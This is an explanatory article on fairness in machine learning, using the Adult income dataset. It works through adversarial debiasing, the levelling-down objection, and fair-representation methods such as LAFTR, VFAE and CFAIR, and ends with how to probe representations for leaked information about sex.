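The predictor in the Adult experiment is the same kind of logistic regression as the unconstrained classifier. Zhang and colleagues trained it for equalized odds, so the adversary sees the true class y as well as the score. It first sharpens the score and then combines it with y:

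s = σ((1 + |c|) × σ⁻¹(ŷ))

ẑ = w₂ · [s, s·y, s·(1 − y)] + b

The function σ⁻¹ turns the score back into the weighted sum behind it. Multiplying this sum by 1 + |c|, where c is a learned number, pushes scores away from 0.5. At c = 0, scores don't change. At c = 9, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.98 and a score of 0.4 becomes 0.02. With a very large c, the adversary receives practically only the yes-or-no prediction. Adding 1 to |c| keeps training from getting stuck at a point where the adversary's output doesn't depend on the score.

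Zhang and colleagues intended this adversary to learn any function of the true class and the prediction, but the formula as printed doesn't quite allow that. Every term containing y is multiplied by s, so when s is close to zero the output is close to b for low and high earners alike. The adversary therefore can't use the true class among people with a negative prediction. A reimplementation should give it y as a separate input.

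This flaw may have contributed to a problem that Zhang and colleagues report. Their first attempts ran into local minima and often produced classifiers closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. An adversary that can't fully account for the true class would push the classifier toward demographic parity, since it would use even legitimate differences in scores to predict sex.

To address this, they increased the strength over time, setting α = √t, where t counts the training steps, and shrank the predictor's step size in proportion to 1/t to avoid divergence. At step 10,000, α is 100 and the step size is a ten-thousandth of its starting value, so their product, which governs the push against the adversary, is a hundredth of its starting value. The predictor can therefore learn the income task early, when the adversary has little weight, and the later steps mostly remove information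 about sex. Even so, they call the method "hard to get right and often touchy", because unsuitable settings quickly make it diverge.

Celis and Keswani instead shrink α in proportion to 1/√t. They tried faster and slower rates of decay on Adult and saw little change in accuracy or the ratio. This doesn't refute the growing schedule, because their adversary includes an explicit penalty on the difference between women's and men's scores. They also prove convergence, but in their formulas both models are trained to increase the same quantity. Because the models don't compete, the theorem has little bearing on the method of Zhang and colleagues.

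A more practical idea of theirs is to record the ratio of positive prediction rates during training and keep the most accurate weights among those that reach a chosen ratio, such as 0.8 or 0.9, rather than the final weights. Later drift then does no harm, provided the run produced good weights at some point.

Adversarial debiasing is still criticized as unstable. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compares it on Adult with two methods that add a fixed fairness penalty to the loss. The adversarial classifiers averaged 81.6% accuracy, with a gap in positive predictions of 16.3 ± 7.5 points between groups. The paper's own penalty gave 83.0% accuracy and a gap of 2.1 ± 0.9 points. It also ranked people better, scoring a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner 91% of the time, compared with 83% for the adversarial version. The paper attributes the adversarial results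 to the difficulty of optimizing against an adversary. But this is a brief supplementary test in a paper promoting a rival method, and it reports one setting per method, so better tuning might have narrowed the difference.

### How the gap closed

On the official test set, the debiased classifier of Zhang and colleagues gave these results, with the change from the unconstrained classifier in brackets:

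| | Predicted $50,000 or less | Predicted over $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Women earning $50,000 or less | 4,518 (−193) | 313 (+193) |
| Women earning over $50,000 | 263 (−2) | 327 (+2) |
| Men earning $50,000 or less | 7,071 (+164) | 533 (−164) |
| Men earning over $50,000 | 1,416 (+222) | 1,840 (−222) |

Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, which is about a sixth of what the unconstrained classifier had gained over always predicting the lower class. In return, both error rates became nearly equal:

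| Measure | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Positive predictions | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
| Overall misclassification rate | 7.1% | 10.6% | 17.4% | 17.9% |

The remaining differences in FPR and FNR are not statistically significant (p = 0.25 and 0.62), but this is limited evidence that the error rates are equal. The 95% margin on the FNR gap is over four points, so the true gap could plausibly be as large as five. The results also come from a single debiased run of a method that often fails to converge.

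The gap in positive predictions is still 10 points, roughly what equalized odds requires at Adult's base rates.

Zhang and colleagues also compare their rates with those of Beutel and colleagues and conclude that their own are more equal. They seem to have swapped the earlier work's FPR and FNR, because the gaps they list without debiasing roughly match Beutel and colleagues' figures only if the two rates are switched. Correcting this would not change the conclusion, since the earlier method's remaining gaps are 7 and 15 points either way, but the two experiments used different models and thresholds.

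The classifier correctly identifies only two more high-earning women than before, and 222 fewer high-earning men. About 95% of the narrowing in the FNR gap comes from the rise in men's FNR.

With the adversary, 195 more women get a positive prediction, but 193 of them earn $50,000 or less. Among the women whom the unconstrained classifier had put in the lower class, 5.3% were high earners, so picking 195 of them at random would have found about 10 high earners instead of two. Women's FPR and FNR would then have been 6.3% and 43.2%, just as close to the men's new rates. A difference of about eight women is too small to prove that the adversary damaged the ranking of women, but it clearly did not help the classifier recognize the high earners it had been missing. The debiased classifier makes 576 errors on women, barely fewer than the 590 made by a rule that puts every woman in the lower class.

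### Is this levelling down?

Philosophers call this way of reaching equality levelling down. In *Equality or Priority?*, a 1991 lecture printed in 1995, Parfit discusses the view that inequality is bad in itself. Suppose that half of a population has a well-being of 199 and the other half 200. Reducing everyone to 150 would remove the inequality but make everyone much worse off. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say that this change is in one respect an improvement. The levelling-down objection is that it is not an improvement in any respect.

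*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) applies the objection to classifiers, arguing that many fairness methods level down by default. These methods minimize a gap between groups while preserving as much overall accuracy as possible, and making the better-off group worse off also closes the gap. Making a classifier worse for men requires no new information, but finding more of the high-earning women may require better features or more data.

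Whether the Adult result counts as levelling down depends on how we define a person's interest. If it is the chance of being recognized as a high earner when you are one, the result is almost purely levelling down, since men lose 6.8 points and women gain 0.3. If it is overall accuracy, the result is levelling down in the strict sense, because errors rise for both groups. If the prediction stands for a loan and any loan is a benefit, women gain and men lose, which is redistribution. But nearly all the women who gain would not qualify for the loan, and a loan that a borrower can't repay is a doubtful benefit.

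One defence, that giving more of a limited good to one group means taking from another, explains only part of the loss here. It would apply to a lender with a fixed number of loans, but men lose 386 positive predictions and women gain 195, so about half of the men's loss is not matched by a gain for women. Taking away an entrenched advantage might also justify a loss to the better-off group, but it is hard to see how refusing 222 more qualified men weakens an advantage if qualified women are refused as often as before.

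Egalitarians have other replies. Most of them value well-being as well as equality, so they agree that the drop to 150 is worse all things considered. Parfit (2012) answers that this is not enough, because a moral theory should also be right about which facts make an outcome better, and egalitarianism still counts the levelling down in the outcome's favour. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* maintains that the objection can be resisted. One way is to hold that an outcome can be better without being better for anyone. People who think it bad when the cruel prosper more than the kind, for example, already accept this.

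Another reply drops the claim that inequality is bad in itself. Parfit's deontic egalitarians object to inequality only where it results from unjust treatment. A lender chooses its classifier, so they could object to a higher FNR for women because the lender treats equally qualified applicants unequally. That objection doesn't require anyone to welcome worse results for men. O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that the most plausible forms of egalitarianism do not fit neatly into Parfit's two types, since inequality can be bad in several ways. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, stresses one of these ways, that a system can reinforce a social hierarchy in which some groups count as inferior. On this view, a classifier that recognizes qualified men more reliably than qualified women might do harm beyond the loans it denies, and equal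 rates could have value even if no woman got an extra loan.

These replies show that levelling down is not always pointless, but they are a weak defence of this classifier. It makes far more mistakes about women than before, and only half of its positive predictions for women are correct, which could feed a belief that women are bad risks. It also does not give equally qualified individuals equal chances. In *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, Castro and Loi argue that the relevant kind of fairness concerns the chances of actual individuals, which equal group rates do not equalize. An FNR of 44.6% is an average over women the classifier is nearly certain to identify and others it is nearly certain to miss.

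Levelling down is also possible under a theory of justice that asks only whether people have enough. If the same share of each group must have enough, *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out, a system can comply by lowering the share in every group. A minimum rate for each group, set independently of the other group's rate, prevents this. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* proposes such minimums as an alternative to equal rates. If the classifier had to recognize at least 60% of the high earners in each group, the unconstrained version would fall short by 29 women, and the debiased version by 27 women and 114 men.

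*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines the two ideas by requiring both equality between groups and a baseline for each group. With the unconstrained results as the baseline, men's true positive rate could not fall below 63.3%, so equal opportunity would require the classifier to find 49 more high-earning women. A lower cut-off for women could probably achieve this, but with more false positives among them. It would also treat people differently by sex when classifying them, as the debiased classifier already does by using sex as a feature.

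## Learning a representation that hides the protected attribute

Adversarial debiasing, as Zhang and colleagues used it, corrects one classifier for one task. A bank that shares its customers' records with several other firms has a harder problem, because it doesn't control what those firms train. It can instead use a learned fair representation to change the data before sharing it. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns each record x into a list of numbers r, called the representation. The bank shares r instead of x, and the firms train classifiers on r without any fairness method of their own.

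Madras and colleagues call these parties the data owner and the vendors. Some vendors care only about accuracy and would use a person's sex whenever it improved their predictions. Others might want to discriminate. The owner needs an encoder that keeps the gaps small for both kinds of vendor.

If r has the same distribution among women as among men, any rule a vendor applies to r, such as "approve if the third number is above 2", selects the same share of women as of men. Every classifier built on r therefore satisfies demographic parity, even one designed to discriminate. Zhao and Gordon proved a minimum error for classifiers that satisfy parity, so on the Adult test set every vendor's error rates for women and men add up to at least 19.1 points.

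An encoder that maps everyone to the same r hides sex perfectly, but it also discards all other information. The methods below differ in how they measure what r reveals about sex and in what else they require r to keep.

### Prototypes

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, describe each person as a mixture of K prototypes. A prototype v_k is an invented record with the same features as a real one. A person's share of prototype k is

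M_k(x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j))

where d is the squared distance between the record and the prototype, with a learned weight for each feature. The shares of each person add up to 1, and the nearest prototype gets the largest share. Training chooses the prototypes, the feature weights and a number w_k between 0 and 1 for each prototype, which acts as that prototype's chance of a high income. It minimizes

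A_z · L_z + A_x · L_x + A_y · L_y

The three A's are weights that the developer sets, and the losses are:

- Parity loss, L_z = Σ_k |women's average M_k − men's average M_k|. It is zero when both groups use every prototype equally.
- Reconstruction loss, L_x = Σ (x − x̂)², where x̂ = Σ_k M_k(x) · v_k. It is small when the mixture of prototypes resembles the original record.
- Prediction loss, L_y = Σ [−y log ŷ − (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)], where ŷ = Σ_k M_k(x) · w_k. This is the usual loss of a logistic regression.

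A tiny invented example has four people and one feature, rescaled working hours. There are two prototypes, at 0 and 2 hours, with w = 0.1 and w = 0.9:

| Person | Hours | Share of upper prototype | Reconstructed hours | Predicted chance of high income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-earning woman | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| High-earning woman | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Low-earning man | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
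| High-earning man | 2 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 0.89 |

The women's average share of the upper prototype is 0.26 and the men's is 0.74. The shares of the lower prototype differ by the same 0.48, so the parity loss is 0.96. Moving the prototypes to 0.9 and 1.1 makes everyone's shares more alike:

| Prototypes at | Parity loss | Reconstruction loss | Prediction loss | Gap in average predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
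| 0 and 2 | 0.96 | 0.003 | 1.63 | 39 points |
| 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.20 | 1.92 | 2.48 | 8 points |

With all three weights at 1, the total is 2.60 for the distant prototypes and 4.60 for the close ones, so training would select the distant pair. The close pair has the lower total only if A_z is above about 3.6. It narrows the gap between the groups by representing everyone as nearly average, which also makes the predictions much less informative.

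The parity loss doesn't include predictions, but the gap in average predictions is the sum of w_k times the difference in M_k, so it disappears whenever the parity loss is zero, whatever the values of w. This holds only for average probabilities. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* that one group could have shares of exactly 0 or 1 while the other has shares in between. The averages could still match, but a vendor could tell the groups apart, and a fixed threshold could bring the gap back. The owner could avoid this by drawing one prototype at random for each person, according to the shares, and releasing only its number. Equal average shares would then guarantee parity for any classifier, but the representation would be much cruder.

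Zemel and colleagues also wanted similar people to get similar predictions. Using one mapping for everyone encourages this, because nearby records get nearby mixtures. But they also extend the model with separate feature weights for each group, since the same feature may mean different things in different groups. For example, good economics grades might predict success at university in one community, while excellence in sports might do so in another. Separate weights allow the encoder to map two records differently even if they differ only in sex. A classifier built on the result can therefore show disparate treatment even though the vendor never sees the sex column.

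Louizos and colleagues reran the method on Adult with 50 prototypes. It had the highest accuracy and the smallest gap of all the methods they compared, although a random forest could still partly recover the protected attribute from the representation. They say this attribute is age, but they colour their plot of the Adult records by sex, so they probably swapped the descriptions of two datasets. The good result is specific to Adult, as the method does poorly on newer census data.

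### Censoring with an adversary

Prototypes limit how much detail a representation can hold. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, let a deep neural network compute r freely and train a second network to guess the protected attribute from it. The objective has three parts:

α · L_C + β · L_Dec + γ · L_Adv

L_C is the loss of a classifier that predicts income from r. L_Dec is the error of a decoder, a network that rebuilds the original record from r. L_Adv measures the adversary's success as the average log probability it assigns to a person's actual sex. Training adjusts the encoder, classifier and decoder to reduce the sum, and adjusts the adversary to increase L_Adv. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of predicting income, rebuilding the record and hiding sex.

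In Madras and colleagues' version, the decoder receives the person's sex along with r. Without this input, the decoder could rebuild an entry such as "Husband" only if r contained information about sex, and the reconstruction loss would conflict directly with the adversary's objective. With sex supplied separately, r needs to hold only the rest of the record.

Zhang and colleagues' adversary receives one score per person, so at best it ensures that this score is fair. An adversary that receives the whole representation r can detect differences that the current classifier doesn't use but a later one might, though it also makes training harder. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) reports that the method typically does better against a weak adversary, and therefore tests both a logistic regression and a neural network as the adversary. This conflicts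 with the theory, in which only a strong adversary gives any assurance about later classifiers.

Edwards and Storkey tested their method on Adult and on a diabetes dataset. Their adversary's loss targets demographic parity, and the method does best on that measure in later comparisons. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) compared it with three other representation methods on Adult, using the same network for all four. Edwards and Storkey's method reduced the gap in positive predictions between groups the most.

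### The Variational Fair Autoencoder

Louizos and colleagues avoid the contest with an adversary. They build on the variational autoencoder, whose encoder computes an average μ and a spread σ for each number in r and then draws that number at random from a normal distribution. A decoder rebuilds the record from r and the person's sex z. Training maximizes

average log p(x | r, z) − KL(q(r | x, z), p(r))

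The log term is high when the decoder rebuilds the records well. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution for one person, q, is from a fixed distribution p, the prior. The prior is a normal distribution with average 0 and spread 1, the same for women and men. For each number in r the divergence is

½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

If the encoder marks sex in r by giving women an average of −1 and men an average of +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, the independence prior adds a penalty of 0.5 per person. Marking sex this way doesn't improve reconstruction, because the decoder already receives sex as z. Training therefore favors leaving sex out of r.

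Hiding sex can also remove information about income that a lender needs, since the two are correlated. Louizos and colleagues therefore add a label term, α times the average log probability of the true income class given r, and a second layer of hidden variables for variation in r that income does not explain. (They print the label term with a minus sign, which would reward wrong predictions; Botros and Tomczak (2018) give the correct sign in *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder*.) But the label term can bring information about sex back into r, because most high earners are men, so Louizos and colleagues keep α at only 1 on Adult.

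To remove what remains, they subtract β times a penalty called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the women's representations with the men's:

MMD = average k(woman, woman) + average k(man, man) − 2 × average k(woman, man)

Here k is a similarity, exp(−γ · distance²), which is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for distant ones. Consider two women with representations 0 and 2, and two men who both have 1. Both groups average 1, so a penalty on the difference in averages would be zero. With γ = 1, the average similarity is 0.51 among the women and 1 among the men (including self-pairs), and 0.37 between the groups, so the MMD is 0.51 + 1 − 2 · 0.37 = 0.77. With this kind of similarity and enough data, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Comparing all pairs is slow, so Louizos and colleagues approximate the result with 500 random features.

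On Adult, the MMD penalty considerably reduced the gap in predictions. The autoencoder had lower accuracy and a larger gap than the prototypes, but Louizos and colleagues judge that it best removed the protected attribute while keeping most of the predictive information. A lender that uses only the built-in predictions therefore has reason to prefer the prototypes, whereas a data owner that sends data to unknown vendors should care more about what r reveals about the protected attribute.

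Botros and Tomczak reran the autoencoder on the same data splits, with sex as the protected attribute, and give figures. The gap is the difference between women's and men's average predicted probabilities:

| Method on Adult | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the lower class | 75.0% | 0 points |
| Autoencoder without MMD | 82.0% | 5.4 points |
| Autoencoder with MMD | 81.3% | 2.5 points |
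| Botros and Tomczak's version with MMD | 82.2% | 3.3 points |
| Botros and Tomczak's version with an information penalty | 82.1% | 2.5 points |

The independence prior and the other parts of the model leave a gap of 5.4 points. Adding MMD halves the gap but lowers accuracy by 0.7 points. The paper's own version replaces the standard normal prior with a learned mixture, so that the encoder doesn't have to place everyone's representation near zero. This raises accuracy by almost a point, which is more than the sampling error on one test set, but the paper doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs.

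The information penalty is an odd way to hide sex. It compares the encoder's output for the same record under the labels "woman" and "man", so it is zero for any encoder that ignores the label, even though such an encoder could still pass on everything that "relationship" reveals about sex. The penalty did narrow the gap on Adult, and it worked better than MMD when sex was known for only 5% of the people. In that test, the original autoencoder had a gap of 5.6 points and an accuracy of 82.0% with the information penalty, compared with 8.1 points and 81.5% with MMD. MMD needs known groups to compare, so its estimate becomes poor when few people's sex is known.

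*Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (2019) also compares distributions directly, minimizing a distance between the groups' representations instead of an adversary's ability to predict sex. It plots Adult records before and after to show that the two sexes become hard to tell apart.

### LAFTR and its separate losses

Madras and colleagues kept the three-part objective of Edwards and Storkey and changed the adversary's loss. They call the result LAFTR, for Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations. Let h be the adversary's estimate, between 0 and 1, that a person is a man. For demographic parity,

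L_Adv = women's average (1 − h) + men's average h − 1

An adversary that gives everyone the same h scores 0, and one that is always right scores 1. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true class, and L_Adv is the sum of the same expression computed separately for low earners and high earners. Constraining just one error rate requires only one of these two terms.

This loss has a direct link to the gap in positive predictions. The unconstrained classifier gives a positive prediction to 8.2% of women and 25.4% of men. An adversary could copy it by guessing "man" for everyone with a positive prediction and "woman" for everyone else. It would score

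0.918 + 0.254 − 1 = 0.172

which is exactly the gap of 17.2 points. The same trick works for any classifier built on r, so the best possible adversary always scores at least as high as the largest gap that any vendor could produce. If that adversary scores 0.03, no vendor can produce a gap above 3 points. For equalized odds the score limits the sum of the FPR and FNR gaps, which is 14.9 points for the unconstrained classifier.

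The log loss of Edwards and Storkey lacks this exact link, and Madras and colleagues built an artificial, unbalanced dataset on which it gives the adversary a misleading training signal. Their own loss avoids this problem by averaging within each group, but they admit that it can be hard to optimize with gradients. The guarantee also requires the best possible adversary, and training may not find it.

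In the Adult experiment, they trained the encoder with sex as one of its inputs, froze it, and then trained a new neural network on the representation r with no fairness term, as a vendor would. They repeated this seven times at each adversary weight γ and took the median. The loss designed for a given fairness criterion tended to give the best trade-off between accuracy and the gap on that criterion, especially where gaps were small. Results were uneven at larger gaps, which they attribute to unstable training. They used no reconstruction loss, and the new network predicted the same income label as the encoder's own classifier, so the experiment doesn't test whether r would be useful for other tasks.

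They tested that on insurance and health records, with being over 70 as the protected attribute. The encoder trained with an adversary for one health label, and new classifiers then used r to predict ten other conditions. The sum of the FPR and FNR gaps, averaged over the ten tasks, came to:

| Source of the vendor's data | Average sum of gaps |
|---|---|
| Original records | 26 points |
| Network trained without a fairness term | 24 points |
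| Network trained with a fairness penalty on its predictions | 23 points |
| Network trained against an adversary that saw only predictions | 25 points |
| LAFTR | 16 points |

LAFTR had the smallest gap on seven of the ten tasks. Making the predictions fair on the original task brought almost no benefit on new ones, which is good evidence for applying the adversary to the representation. But 16 points is still a large gap, and on one task LAFTR's gap was 44 points, so the owner in this experiment could not have promised its customers that any later use would be fair.

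### How training for one criterion affects the others

A representation that serves every vendor would ideally also serve every fairness criterion. Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, measured LAFTR on Adult under all three of its losses. They use the definitions of Madras and colleagues, who apply "equal opportunity" to the class with y = 0. On Adult these are the low earners, so the column in question is an FPR gap. Subtracting it from the equalized-odds figure gives the FNR gap:

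| LAFTR trained for | Gap in positive predictions | FPR gap | FNR gap | Equalized-odds gap (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 2.9 points | 2.7 points | 21.7 points | 24.4 points |
| Equalized odds | 12.5 points | 3.7 points | 3.7 points | 7.4 points |
| Equal FPR alone | 9.8 points | 2.2 points | 13.2 points | 15.4 points |

Each version does best on the criterion it was trained for. The version trained for parity has an equalized-odds gap of 24.4 points, larger than the unconstrained logistic regression's 14.9. Almost all of the 24.4-point gap comes from a difference between groups in how often the classifier misses high earners.

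The difference in base rates explains this. To give women positive predictions at the same rate as men, a classifier must label women positive more readily. Suppose it correctly identifies 67% of high-earning women but only 45% of high-earning men, and its FPR is 7.7% for women and 5.0% for men. Women then get positive predictions at a rate of 14.1% and men at 17.0%. These invented rates give the same three gaps as the top row, so the actual classifier may well have similar rates, which would reverse the original disadvantage in FNR.

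Equal error rates on Adult require a gap of roughly 12.5 points, so the gap in the equalized odds row is not a failure of training.

The data owner therefore has to choose the fairness criterion before releasing the data. A lender that buys a parity representation and wants equal false negative rates may do worse with it than with the original records. Song and colleagues report accuracy only for the version trained for parity (82.1%) and don't report variation between runs, so we can't tell from the table which version loses the most accuracy.

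### Matching women and men within each income class

For equalized odds, the distributions of r need to match among low earners and, separately, among high earners. Zhao and colleagues assign one adversary to each class. Their method, CFAIR, trains the encoder and classifier to minimize

BER(ŷ, y) − λ · [BER of h₀ among low earners + BER of h₁ among high earners]

The balanced error rate (BER) is the sum of a classifier's FPR and FNR. In the brackets, it measures how badly the adversaries h₀ and h₁ predict sex, and each adversary is trained to minimize its own term. If no possible h₀ or h₁ can beat chance, women and men of the same class have the same distribution of r. Any rule applied to r then selects the same share of women and men in each class, so every vendor's classifier satisfies equalized odds.

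Matching within classes also avoids the minimum error of 19.1 points, which applies only under demographic parity.

Zhao and colleagues had a further aim, equal overall error rates for women and men. Under equalized odds the gap in these is

difference in base rates × |FPR − FNR|

For the debiased classifier of Zhang and colleagues, with an FPR of about 7% and an FNR of about 44%, this gives 19.1 × 0.37 = 7.1 points, close to the actual 7.3. The gap disappears if FPR and FNR are equal. If both were 20%, for example, the classifier would misclassify 20% of women and 20% of men, whatever their base rates.

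This is why CFAIR uses the balanced error rate for income too. It weights the two classes equally, so on Adult one missed high earner counts as much as three false positives. In the experiment, the gap in overall error rates stayed around 12 points for every other method and fell almost to zero for CFAIR at the strongest setting, λ = 1,000, but the sum of the two groups' error rates rose substantially. With so few high earners, a classifier can bring its FNR down to the level of its FPR only by producing many more false positives. On the COMPAS data, where nearly half of the people are in the positive class, CFAIR lost less accuracy than the other fair representations.

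Equal error rates are probably not worth the trade-off on Adult, because the gap between groups mostly reflects their different base rates, and closing it corrects no obvious disadvantage.

A variant that uses the balanced loss only in the adversaries avoids most of this drawback and suits a developer who wants only equalized odds. It narrowed the equalized-odds gap on Adult more than LAFTR did. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the separate adversaries and to using a log loss instead of LAFTR's absolute differences. They changed both at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one helped or settle the disagreement with Madras and colleagues about which loss is better.

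### Setting the permitted leakage in advance

All these methods have weights such as γ or A_z, and nobody knows beforehand what gap a given weight will produce. The developer has to train many encoders and pick one. Song and colleagues instead let the developer state a limit ε and solve

maximize I(x; r | z) subject to I(r; z) < ε

I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. I(r; z) is how much r reveals about sex. It equals the adversary's lowest possible loss without r (0.636 on the Adult test set) minus its lowest possible loss with r. I(x; r | z) is how much r reveals about the rest of the record once sex is known, and the aim is to keep as much of this as possible.

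Neither quantity is easy to compute, so the method uses substitutes. The decoder's success at rebuilding the record gives a lower bound on I(x; r | z). The method has two estimates of the leakage. C₁ is the average KL divergence from the prior, as in the Variational Fair Autoencoder. It is never below the true leakage, but it also counts useful information, so a strict limit on it makes r less informative. C₂ comes from an adversary and is closer to the true leakage only if the adversary is nearly optimal.

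Training then minimizes

reconstruction loss + λ₁ · (C₁ − ε₁) + λ₂ · (C₂ − ε₂)

and adjusts the weights λ₁ and λ₂ as it goes. While C₂ exceeds its limit, λ₂ grows and pushes the leakage down. Song and colleagues show that the older methods approximately solve the same problem with fixed weights. Zemel and colleagues' A_z/A_x and LAFTR's γ/β both play the part of λ₂, with λ₁ at zero, and the Variational Fair Autoencoder sets λ₁ to 1.

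For each limit tested, one run of the method gave a more informative representation than the best of 25 runs with fixed weights. Another test on Adult limited the leakage for parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity all to 0.1. A logistic regression trained on the resulting representation had a 5.7-point gap in positive predictions and a 12.3-point equalized-odds gap. LAFTR did better on whichever criterion it was trained for but usually worse on the others, so limiting all three is useful to a data owner who doesn't know which criterion a vendor will need.

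Song and colleagues say non-experts can interpret the limit, which is only partly true. If r were a single yes-or-no entry, with "yes" for 30% of women and 70% of men, a classifier that copied it would have a 40-point gap. Yet on Adult the entry would reveal only 0.07 units of information about sex, so a limit of 0.1 would permit it. The 5.7-point gap came from how the training went, and the limit alone did not ensure it. On Adult the gap widened as Song and colleagues raised ε, so an owner can use the limit to adjust the gap but still has to measure the result.

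### Differential Adjusted Parity

Later work has moved away from adversaries because they make training unstable. Sahyouni, Vowels and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations*, train a network to do equally well on women and men, and expect its representation to lose information about sex as a result. Their measure is

adjusted parity = (S − S_R) / (1 − S_R) × (1 − σ / σ_max)

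S is the balanced accuracy, averaged over women and men. S_R is the balanced accuracy of random guessing, 0.5 for two classes. σ is the standard deviation between the groups' balanced accuracies, and σ_max is its largest possible value, 0.5 for two groups. If the balanced accuracy is 80% for women and 84% for men, S is 0.82, σ is 0.02, and adjusted parity is 0.64 × 0.96 = 0.61. Random guessing for everyone gives 0, so the network can't score well by being equally inaccurate for both sexes. For training, predicted probabilities replace yes-or-no predictions so that the measure changes smoothly, and the ordinary loss is included as a second term.

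Equal balanced accuracy is a weaker condition than equalized odds. A classifier could correctly classify 90% of high-earning women and 70% of low-earning women, but 70% of high-earning men and 90% of low-earning men. Balanced accuracy would be 80% for both sexes, so σ would be zero, but the FPR and FNR gaps would each be 20 points.

The Adult results are correspondingly mixed. Sahyouni and colleagues trained balanced random forests, which give both income classes equal importance, on each representation. At the strongest fairness setting, their equalized-odds gap was 44.1% smaller and their gap in positive predictions 18.6% smaller than those of Edwards and Storkey's method, the next best. (The 22.5% improvement in demographic parity in their abstract comes from the COMPAS data.) For ten settings that they single out as performing well, they report these ranges:

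| Measure on Adult | Range over ten settings |
|---|---|
| Adjusted parity | 0.59 to 0.64 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 5.2 to 12.6 points |
| Gap in positive predictions | 18.5 to 27.1 points |

The smallest equalized-odds gap, 5.2 points, has a standard deviation of 5.2 points over five runs, so a developer who trains once could get a much larger gap. The gap in positive predictions is at least 18.5 points in these settings, which is about the same as the difference between women's and men's base rates.

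LAFTR's gap of 2.9 points is far smaller than Sahyouni and colleagues', but the two aren't directly comparable. Balanced random forests make many more positive predictions than an ordinary classifier, which widens the gap. Before any strong fairness setting, Sahyouni and colleagues' gap was already 27.6 points, compared with 17.2 for the unconstrained logistic regression. Their method then narrowed it by about 10 points and the equalized-odds gap by about 8, while income accuracy fell by less than 2.5 points. That is a reasonable trade-off for a developer who mainly wants similar error rates and stable training. An owner who needs demographic parity from every vendor would still have to use the older methods.

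## Testing what a representation still reveals

Training against an adversary ends when the adversary can no longer tell women from men. The vendors who receive the representation will train other models, perhaps much larger ones, and the encoder can no longer adapt to them. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, tried this on Adult. They trained three encoders adversarially, froze them, and trained a new classifier to predict sex from each representation:

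| Method | Accuracy of the adversary used in training | Accuracy of the new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 50.0% | 85.2% |
| LAFTR | 72.1% | 84.6% |

The paper's appendix says its scores are balanced accuracies, here the average of the shares of women and men identified correctly, so guessing gives 50%. Even if some entries were plain accuracies, 85% would be far above the 67% from always answering "man". MaxEnt-ARL had reduced its own adversary's accuracy to chance, but its representation still hid almost nothing about sex. For comparison, *Fair Representation* (Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, 2021) recovered sex with a balanced accuracy of 84.6% from a representation trained only to rebuild the records.

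The sensitive attribute was easy to recover from these encoders' representations. LAFTR's adversary had one hidden layer of 8 neurons, while the new classifier that recovered the attribute had three layers of 200. For the other two methods, simple preprocessing of the representation was enough.

The adversary may be too small, and training may also stop far from the best encoder. Balunović and colleagues built an artificial dataset with two features, where a perfect encoder flips the signs of both features for one group. This makes the groups identical and leaves the label easy to predict. Adversarial training from 100 random starting points rarely found a representation that hid the group.

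### Running the test

A data owner can test a frozen encoder as follows:

1. Compute the representation r for everyone, and divide the people into training, validation and test sets.
2. Train several classifiers, called probes, to predict sex from r. They should include a linear model, a tree-based model and a large neural network.
3. Choose the best probe on the validation set and compare its balanced accuracy on the test set with 50%.
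4. Train classifiers on r that make the gap between women and men as large as possible, and measure that gap.

On the official Adult test set, the balanced accuracy of a probe that is only guessing varies by about 0.8 points either side of 50%, so a result of 52% indicates a leak.

*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) applies the same kind of test to language models, predicting patients' recorded race from a model's internal representation of their medical notes. It samples equally from five groups, with 20,000 records for training and 2,500 each for validation and testing. Alongside a linear probe, it uses a small neural network to detect information the linear probe might miss. In *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024), Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues choose the probe with AutoML, software that searches over preprocessing steps, model types and settings.

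Whoever runs the test should have no stake in its result. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) points out that a data user who cares only about accuracy has a perverse incentive to test the representation with a weak learner, because a weak learner makes it look fair.

### Why plain accuracy misleads

About two thirds of the people in Adult are men, so a probe can be right 67% of the time by always guessing male. In *Learning to Ignore*, a probe on the fair representation correctly identified 98% of the men and 2.7% of the women. Its plain accuracy was about 66%, but its balanced accuracy was only 50.4%.

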